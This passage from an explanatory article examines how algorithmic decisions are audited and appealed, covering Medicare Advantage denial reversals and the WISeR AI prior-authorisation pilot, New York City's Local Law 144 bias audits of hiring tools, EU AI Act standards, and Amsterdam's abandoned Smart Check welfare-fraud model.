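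Missing paperwork also doesn't easily explain why reversal rates differ between services. The hospital association AHA reports that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 95% for skilled nursing. For paperwork to explain that gap, hospitals would have to omit documents far more often when they send patients to nursing facilities. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing denials, which is hard to reconcile with a careful first review, whatever the reason for each reversal. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that insurers should have to state why they reversed each denial, which would settle much of this argument.

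### Why the people who appeal are unusual

The economist Steven Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) models who appeals. It assumes that people who lose a case have some idea whether the decision was wrong, and that the appeal body can usually recognise a real error. People with a good case therefore appeal because they expect to win, while the others expect to lose and save themselves the expense. Society then corrects errors without paying to hear every case twice.

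Suppose a treatment is worth $1,000 to a patient and an appeal costs $200 in time and trouble. If the insurer was wrong to deny coverage, the patient wins 90% of the time, so an appeal is worth $900 on average and the patient appeals. If the insurer was right, the patient wins 10% of the time, so an appeal is worth $100 and the patient does not appeal. Appeals then succeed 90% of the time, and every denial that goes unappealed was correct. In this example, an appeals system that worked well would have a very high overturn rate.

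Now suppose that half of the wrongly denied patients are so ill that appealing is as burdensome to them as losing $950. They give up, while the other half still appeal and win 90% of their cases. The overturn rate is the same as before, but 55% of the wrongful denials now stand instead of 10%.

Medicare patients often look more like this second group. Few know the coverage rules well enough to judge whether a denial was wrong. Yaver notes that some have cognitive decline and depend on relatives who have never dealt with such a system. Appeal rates also vary by insurer. Patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health and 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals. Differences in the strength of patients' cases are unlikely to explain this twelvefold gap.

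### What a random audit adds

A reviewer can estimate how many denials are wrong by checking a random sample, whether or not anyone appealed them. In the example of 100 denials, suppose doctors examine 200 randomly chosen unappealed denials from a large insurer with the same proportions and find that 10% were wrong. This adds about nine wrong denials to the ten reversals. The sampling error on the 10% figure is about four percentage points either way, so the total share of wrong denials is between about 15% and 22%. Without the sample, it could be anywhere from 10% to 98%.

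The inspector general's 2022 report used an audit of this kind, with a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules checked the files, and doctors judged medical necessity where needed. If the first doctor thought the care necessary, a panel of three judged the case. Excluding a few ineligible cases left 247 denials, and in 33 of them the request had met Medicare's rules, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The inspector general estimated that this was true of 13% of all denials that week. The same office had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of appealed denials from 2014 to 2016.

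So the overturn rate greatly overstated how often insurers were wrong, but appeals left most of the errors uncorrected. The Medicare Rights Center, which advises patients, notes that the insurers reversed only 3% of the prior authorisation denials. Even if every reversal corrected an error, about one denial in ten was wrong and never reversed.

The audit covers only one week in 2019, before the 2023 rule, and its reviewers saw only the records that insurers supplied. Doctors can also disagree about what care is necessary. When the report came out, AHIP objected that it gave a misleading impression, since insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. That figure is relevant to how often patients are denied, but not to whether the denials were correct.

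Audits can also lead to corrections beyond the case being reviewed. When the inspector general asked about one unpaid physiotherapy bill, the insurer found that its software had chosen the wrong taxpayer number for the clinic, and that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

Repeating the exercise every year would cost little by Medicare's standards. Reviewing 250 denials at each of 15 insurers means reading 3,750 files, less than 0.1% of a year's denials. CMS already reads samples of denials when it audits insurers, but it doesn't calculate how many were wrong. It is now testing the collection of more detailed data on requests and denials, and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. These data will show which services insurers deny most, but someone will still have to read the files to find out whether the denials were right.

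### The case for prior authorisation

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they do more, and some of what they do is useless or fraudulent. AHIP cites a 2018 estimate by the inspector general, based on a sample, that Medicare had paid $5.7 billion for inpatient rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary. This is the same kind of evidence as the audit of denials, and it shows that wrongful payments occur as well as wrongful denials. An insurer that approved everything would avoid wrongful denials but waste a great deal of money.

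Prior authorisation can also work. KFF reports that a CMS trial on repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys saved about $650 million in four years, and that CMS extended it nationwide in 2020. Insurers say they are requiring approval less often, and according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, they cut prior authorisations by 11% in the year or so after promising reforms in June 2025. The typical wait for a first decision in 2025 was about a day.

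CMS makes a similar argument for WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial that began in January 2026. CMS's *WISeR Model RFA*, its invitation to contractors, puts waste at an estimated 25% of US health spending. One target is skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years.

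### How WISeR works

WISeR brings prior authorisation by AI to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of treatment, including skin substitutes, steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Emergency care and care that would be dangerous to delay are exempt. CMS hired six technology companies, whose software compares the patient's records with Medicare's rules. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision. Doctors can skip the prior authorisation request, but the company that would have reviewed it may then examine the claim before Medicare pays it.

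The contractors earn a percentage of what Medicare saves on the care they stop, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records of the programme. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that the records show contractors keep up to 25% of the savings, and that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". At 25%, a contractor would earn $250 for stopping a $1,000 treatment and nothing for approving it. A denial that the patient later overturns presumably saves nothing, so contractors would profit only from the denials that stand.

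CMS may exempt doctors from review if their requests almost always succeed. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says that its software only speeds up approvals and never denies care. But according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, officials and the company estimated that only 62% of Texas requests succeeded at the first attempt. Clinicians must therefore be issuing, or at least signing, many denials. How closely they read the files is not public.

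The pilot's early months went badly for some patients. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington State whose back pain left him unable to walk, waited three weeks for a denial and another four for an approval. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS sent information requests or demands for corrective plans to at least four of the six contractors in the first three months. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it, according to Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*.

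Treatment has fallen under WISeR. The health researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5% (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Services outside the programme did not change noticeably, so WISeR probably caused the declines. Neprash said they could not yet say "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

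CMS could partly answer this question by having doctors with no share in the savings review a random sample of denied requests. That would miss patients whose doctors had stopped making requests. To learn what happened to those patients, researchers would have to compare pain, falls and later hospital stays in the six WISeR states with those elsewhere. CMS reportedly plans to extend WISeR to MRI scans and cancer care.

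## Who writes the audit: New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City requires a yearly audit of software that sorts job applicants, whereas Medicare has no regular audit of how many denials are wrong. Under Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021 and the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no government had required bias audits of commercial software before.

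The council left most of the detail to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which decided what counts as a hiring tool and what counts as evidence of bias.

### How the rules narrowed the law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The law did not define "substantially assist", so the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) did. Under the rule, the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

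Suppose two banks use the same program to score job applications. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's opinion 35% and a written test 25%. The second gives the score 40%, the recruiter's opinion 40% and the test 20%. Only the first bank needs an audit, because the second bank's score does not outweigh the recruiter's opinion. Applicants cannot see these weights, and each bank decides whether the law applies to it.

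The rule also requires that a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. If a manager writes a filter that rejects everyone with a six-month gap in their work history, the law does not apply, however many people it rejects. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research that found industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool.

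The notice to candidates must explain how to request a different selection process, but the rule does not require employers to offer one. A candidate who objects to the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

### One ratio as the evidence of bias

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool advances 50% of the men and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

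US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and under the city's guidance employers need not act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In one worked example in the department's rule, an invented employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could keep using the tool once it had published that figure.

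The ratio does not show whether a tool can pick good workers. A program that chose at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1 and would be useless. A fair test of something the job requires could also produce a ratio of 0.6. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes the connection to the job the central question about any screening device. The city's audit does not address that question.

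The ratio also does not reflect the number of applicants. If a tool selects three of 10 women and five of 10 men, the ratio is 0.6, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio is the same if the tool selects 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, although that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

For tools that score candidates, the department replaced the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio between the groups' rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for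 women, and the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for the documents the law requires, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

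These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, others may have decided that their tools fall outside the definition, and a few may have paid for an audit without publishing it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

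Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. An employer might have good financial reasons to do this, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more.

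Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference from the earlier result comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit of one tool contains up to 23 ratios, and if 2.3% of all ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about four in ten audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

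Audit quality is a bigger problem. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rule allows when there are too few records. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results had no connection to how the tool treats people.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a tool selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of the most selected group, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for Black applicants would be 30% and the ratio 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They thought it unlikely that all the unknown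 applicants belonged to one group, but when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints and had received two in that time, as Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was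 told to complain to the employer. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.)

The department had found one problem among 32 companies, but when the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had posted audits, so neither count covers employers that had posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. But two complaints are weak evidence that employers comply, since an applicant who never got a notice has no reason to complain. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Wright and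 colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found it does have that power.

The department has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in 2026. In September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In October the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees, and a bill from May would create an office to take complaints about AI. None of these measures changes the impact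 ratio or the definition of a covered tool.

A change in state law may matter more. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to say that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. An employer whose tool has such effects must show that the tool is related to the job, that the business needs it, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. The city's audit does not cover this justification. The change also makes it riskier for employers to publish a low ratio, although in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects.

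### Regulators, paid auditors or outside researchers

The city's rules set a formula for the impact ratio, but Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave it to the auditor how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The formula also left room for disagreement. By definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained one that did, mostly because auditors differed over which group to use for comparison.

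The independence rule excludes auditors who helped build or sell the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reports embarrassing numbers may lose next year's work. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, and none of its published audits recorded a failure, possibly because clients don't publish failures. Wright and colleagues note that, in pollution control, researchers have caught outside auditors reporting false data.

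Auditors do know the subject, though. Filippi and colleagues, who criticised the median measure before the law took effect, worked at Holistic AI. Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI together produced more than half of the audit reports in the later collection. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by another group of practitioners, adds to the ratio checks on how a company governs its tool and assesses its risks. But the law requires only the ratio, so a client who wants to comply cheaply can hire an auditor who calculates nothing else.

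Outside researchers do not depend on the client's fee, but they need access. Gerchick and colleagues propose that companies let auditors run any test they like on a system through an online connection, without seeing its internal weights. Researchers could use the same arrangement. The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues shows how much outsiders can find when they have the records. But researchers choose their own topics and have no duty to repeat an audit every year. Vendors may also doubt researchers' neutrality, since Gerchick and one of the five co-authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring.

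The department could require auditors to measure selection rates at the cut-off an employer uses, and to send every report to one public collection, which Gerchick and colleagues also recommend. Researchers could then check the reports. If the city assigned the auditors and charged employers for the audits, auditors would not risk losing a client by reporting an unwelcome result. These changes would not reach employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them, so the law's definition of a hiring tool would also have to change. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

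### Europe's tests come from standards bodies

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, and the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting the tests at the European Commission's request. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a system that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but only after the EU has listed the standards in its Official Journal. The Commission first reviews whether each standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

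Under Article 43 of the Act, companies that develop hiring software assess their own compliance and don't need an outside certifier. The standards matter a great deal because the companies applying them also want to sell their products.

EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work, so it cannot replace a test for bias. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and a draft on record-keeping went out for comment in May. The record-keeping standard is due for publication in May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development.

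National standards bodies and other interested parties can comment on the drafts. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some delayed standards could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well. In that case, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A disability group that objects to a test may therefore see it take effect unchanged. A large software company can also pay someone to follow 35 drafts more easily than a small charity can.

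New York's audit is much narrower than the European requirements, which also cover risk management, data quality and human oversight. The EU puts the main duties on the developer, which has the model, while New York puts them on employers, who usually rent it. But in New York someone outside the company does the calculation, and anyone who finds the report can read it, whereas a European developer's self-assessment stays in its files unless a regulator asks for it.

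### What an audit misses and an appeal could catch

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 250 of the men and 150 of the women. As with the hospital algorithm, an audit would reveal a pattern that no single case shows. But it would not show which of the 350 rejected women deserved an interview.

An appeal could do that for one person. If the software had read a woman's nursing licence as expired, she could send in the licence and have someone look again. Such a mistake would hardly affect an audit's results. If the software made the same mistake with three women and the employer then put them forward, the ratio would rise from 0.600 to 0.612.

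Local Law 144 provides only the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists a missing audit, a missing summary and a missing notice as grounds for complaint, but not a wrong rejection.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes something between an audit and an appeal. It describes a method that checks individual decisions for the influence of characteristics such as race or sex, and recommends sending suspicious ones to a person for review. Reviewers could then find questionable decisions even if nobody had complained. However, the method needs sensitive data about each applicant, which employers often lack.

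People can also challenge hiring tools in court. Derek Mobley applied for more than 150 jobs through Workday's software and says that it discriminated against him because of his age. New York's audit does not measure age discrimination. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* reports that in July 2024 a federal court in California let his case against Workday itself proceed, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the case to go ahead on behalf of other older applicants too. To win, they will probably need evidence like an audit's, showing how the software treated older applicants as a group.

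## Asking the people affected: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

New York's law specifies what auditors must measure, and job applicants had no part in choosing those measures. Amsterdam consulted the people its software would assess, after a national scandal had shown the harm such software could do.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted a "risk classification model" to check claims for childcare benefit, which helps parents pay for daycare. The model was a form of AI that learned partly on its own which applicants were likely to submit wrong claims. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), when the model selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. The legal scholar Cofone adds in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that dual nationality raised a family's score, and that civil servants reviewing a flagged claim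 had no information about why the model had flagged it.

Parents then had to prove their entitlement with contracts, invoices and evidence that they had paid their own share of the fees. For years, they could lose the whole year's benefit over a missing document. They also had to answer a suspicion that even the reviewer could not explain. Cofone counts more than 26,000 wrongly accused families. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, gives a figure of nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or migrants' children. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

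### What Smart Check learned from

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers in the city check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

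The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". An application fit this label if staff thought it contained meaningful errors, so an honest mistake could count as well as fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted the label was open to subjective interpretation.

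The records also covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them had the label, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab warned that if caseworkers had been wrong more often about one ethnic group, the model could learn to rate that group as risky.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefits, assets, income, housing and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An older scorecard in Amsterdam had explicitly used gender, neighbourhood, education and parenthood.

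The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which scores each fact separately and adds up the scores, so officials can see how much each fact contributed. A total above 0.56 led to a flag. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, caution that how the model arrives at each score is still opaque, and that the city could justify a flag only in statistical terms that even experts may struggle with. They also found no explanation of why the city chose machine learning over simpler written rules.

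According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, a flag alone did not reject anyone. One employee would check whether an investigation was worthwhile, another would carry it out and a third would decide on the benefit. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved.

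### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results by group:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
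| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. Adjusting the model cannot remove all the gaps at once, because staff considered a different share of each group's applications worth investigating. The figures imply that this share was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If the model had flagged 30% of the people not worth investigating in each group, the last row would be equal. But it would have wrongly flagged about 16% of all Dutch applicants (30% of 53%) and 12% of the others (30% of 40%), so the row above would be unequal. The 47% and 60% also rest on staff judgments, which could be biased.

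The city chose to equalise across groups the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged. It reasoned that investigating people without cause harms them and that this burden should fall evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

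To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 investigations of people with Western nationalities, 40 of them justified, and 100 of people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them justified. Giving each of the 40 justified Western cases a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 justified non-Western cases a weight of about 0.83 makes both groups count as 50 justified cases. Swapping the weights for the unjustified cases, so that Western cases get 0.83 and non-Western cases get 1.25, makes those count as 50 per group too. Nationality then no longer predicts the label.

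This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the developers did not correct for anything else, and the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that this bias would be hard to detect. Internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city prepared to use it on real applications.

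### What the welfare recipients could change

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's own account, *Slimme Check* (openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), the council had given valuable input on the design.

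According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, council members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, and considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregularities. They put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. The city was also looking for honest errors, so 3% is not exactly the relevant figure, but it may be close. If caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants and more than half of the investigations found nothing, they found irregularities for at most about 3.5% of applicants.

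The developers removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. So the council could change the model but not its target, and it could not stop the project. Its members wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to report every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. A better way to choose whom to investigate would not solve any of those problems. De Zwart suggested a different target, people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

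The city was not entirely free to choose either. After the investigation appeared, a spokesperson said that national welfare law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". But no law required the city to use a model for its first screening.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council being consulted would never have supported Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. If he is right, the consultation could only have led to adjustments, and the city should have told the members so. In its later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, on openresearch.amsterdam, the city tells officials to be clear from the start about what participants can influence. Elected politicians had little more say at this stage. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project in the month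 the pilot was due to start and felt the city council was "being informed".

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The city had built the model to flag fewer people, but it flagged more than the caseworkers had. The reporters do not give the number. A flag was about as likely to be right as before.

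The biases had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The same was true, to some degree, of Dutch nationals compared with non-Dutch applicants, as it had been with the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not tested for.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict even though Lighthouse Reports worked from results that the city had calculated for it. The city failed to reproduce some of its own results exactly. A clean comparison with caseworkers was impossible because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced them in the first screening.

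Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to the threshold. The training records contained far more investigation-worthy cases than ordinary applications do, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Raising it would have been easy, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap would be about 22%. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. For a smaller group, such as migrant women with children, a few months of applications would provide very little evidence.

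De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing. In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending the project because its usefulness did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and he later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city council agreed in April 2024 not to continue.

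### Would a fair model have been acceptable?

The contrast with Rotterdam seems to strongly support testing a system before adopting it. Rotterdam used a welfare risk model with more than 60 inputs from 2017 to 2021 and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam checked, first without consequences for applicants and then in a limited trial, and stopped within months. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker thought the money could have paid for more staff to have personal contact with residents.

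But the city stopped Smart Check because of its test results, and the Participation Council had objected before there were any. The model would have passed the city's fairness test if it had wrongly put exactly 15% of the applicants in every group under suspicion. With better figures, the city would probably have gone ahead. Narayanan argues more generally that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people.

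Applicants were also treated as suspects long before the software existed. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, lost her benefits after a neighbour who worked for the welfare office secretly recorded a male friend's visits. She won in court. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that when the city stopped it, the work went back to caseworkers whose bias the city had just measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

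Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, answers that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory too. Some recipients and their advocates still saw a particular danger in software. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that it would make errors harder to correct, because officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls". However, the city learned how its caseworkers' mistakes were distributed only because it was building a model, though it could have measured this without one.

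De Zwart also questions whether a government may use past data to judge future behaviour that it cannot predict. This objection is weaker for Smart Check than for a tool that forecasts crime, because any error is already in the application and an investigator can find it. The objection that the city singles people out because they resemble others who made mistakes still applies.

Researchers disagree about whether that is ever acceptable. Meuwese and colleagues describe advice on the Rotterdam model from a committee of experts and stakeholders convened by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit to which all three belong. The committee would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, alongside manual selection and random samples. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) rejects risk profiling, which its subtitle calls "a smokescreen for structural discrimination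 and inequality".

Random samples, like the one in the Medicare audit, would include people whom nobody suspected, a group the old investigations left out. Being picked at random also feels less like an accusation. But if about 3% of applications contain something worth finding, about 97 of every 100 random checks would trouble someone for nothing, compared with somewhat more than half of the investigations that caseworkers started. That is a reason to keep the samples small and use them mainly to measure errors.

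### What Amsterdam has done since

Bodaar told the reporters in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city has not given up algorithms in general. Its executive wrote to the city's audit office in October 2023 that giving them up was neither possible nor desirable (City of Amsterdam, 2023).

A promised report on bias among caseworkers had been postponed several times by June 2025. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, lists other measures against bias, such as training and having a second employee check every decision. Its plans for lower fines, a sharper distinction between deliberate abuse and mistakes, and shorter repayment periods for unintentional debts come closer to what the Participation Council wanted. The letter reports 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, and only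 four since 2020 whose description mentions discrimination. As with the hospital algorithm, individual complaints could not have revealed the pattern, which here was that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often.

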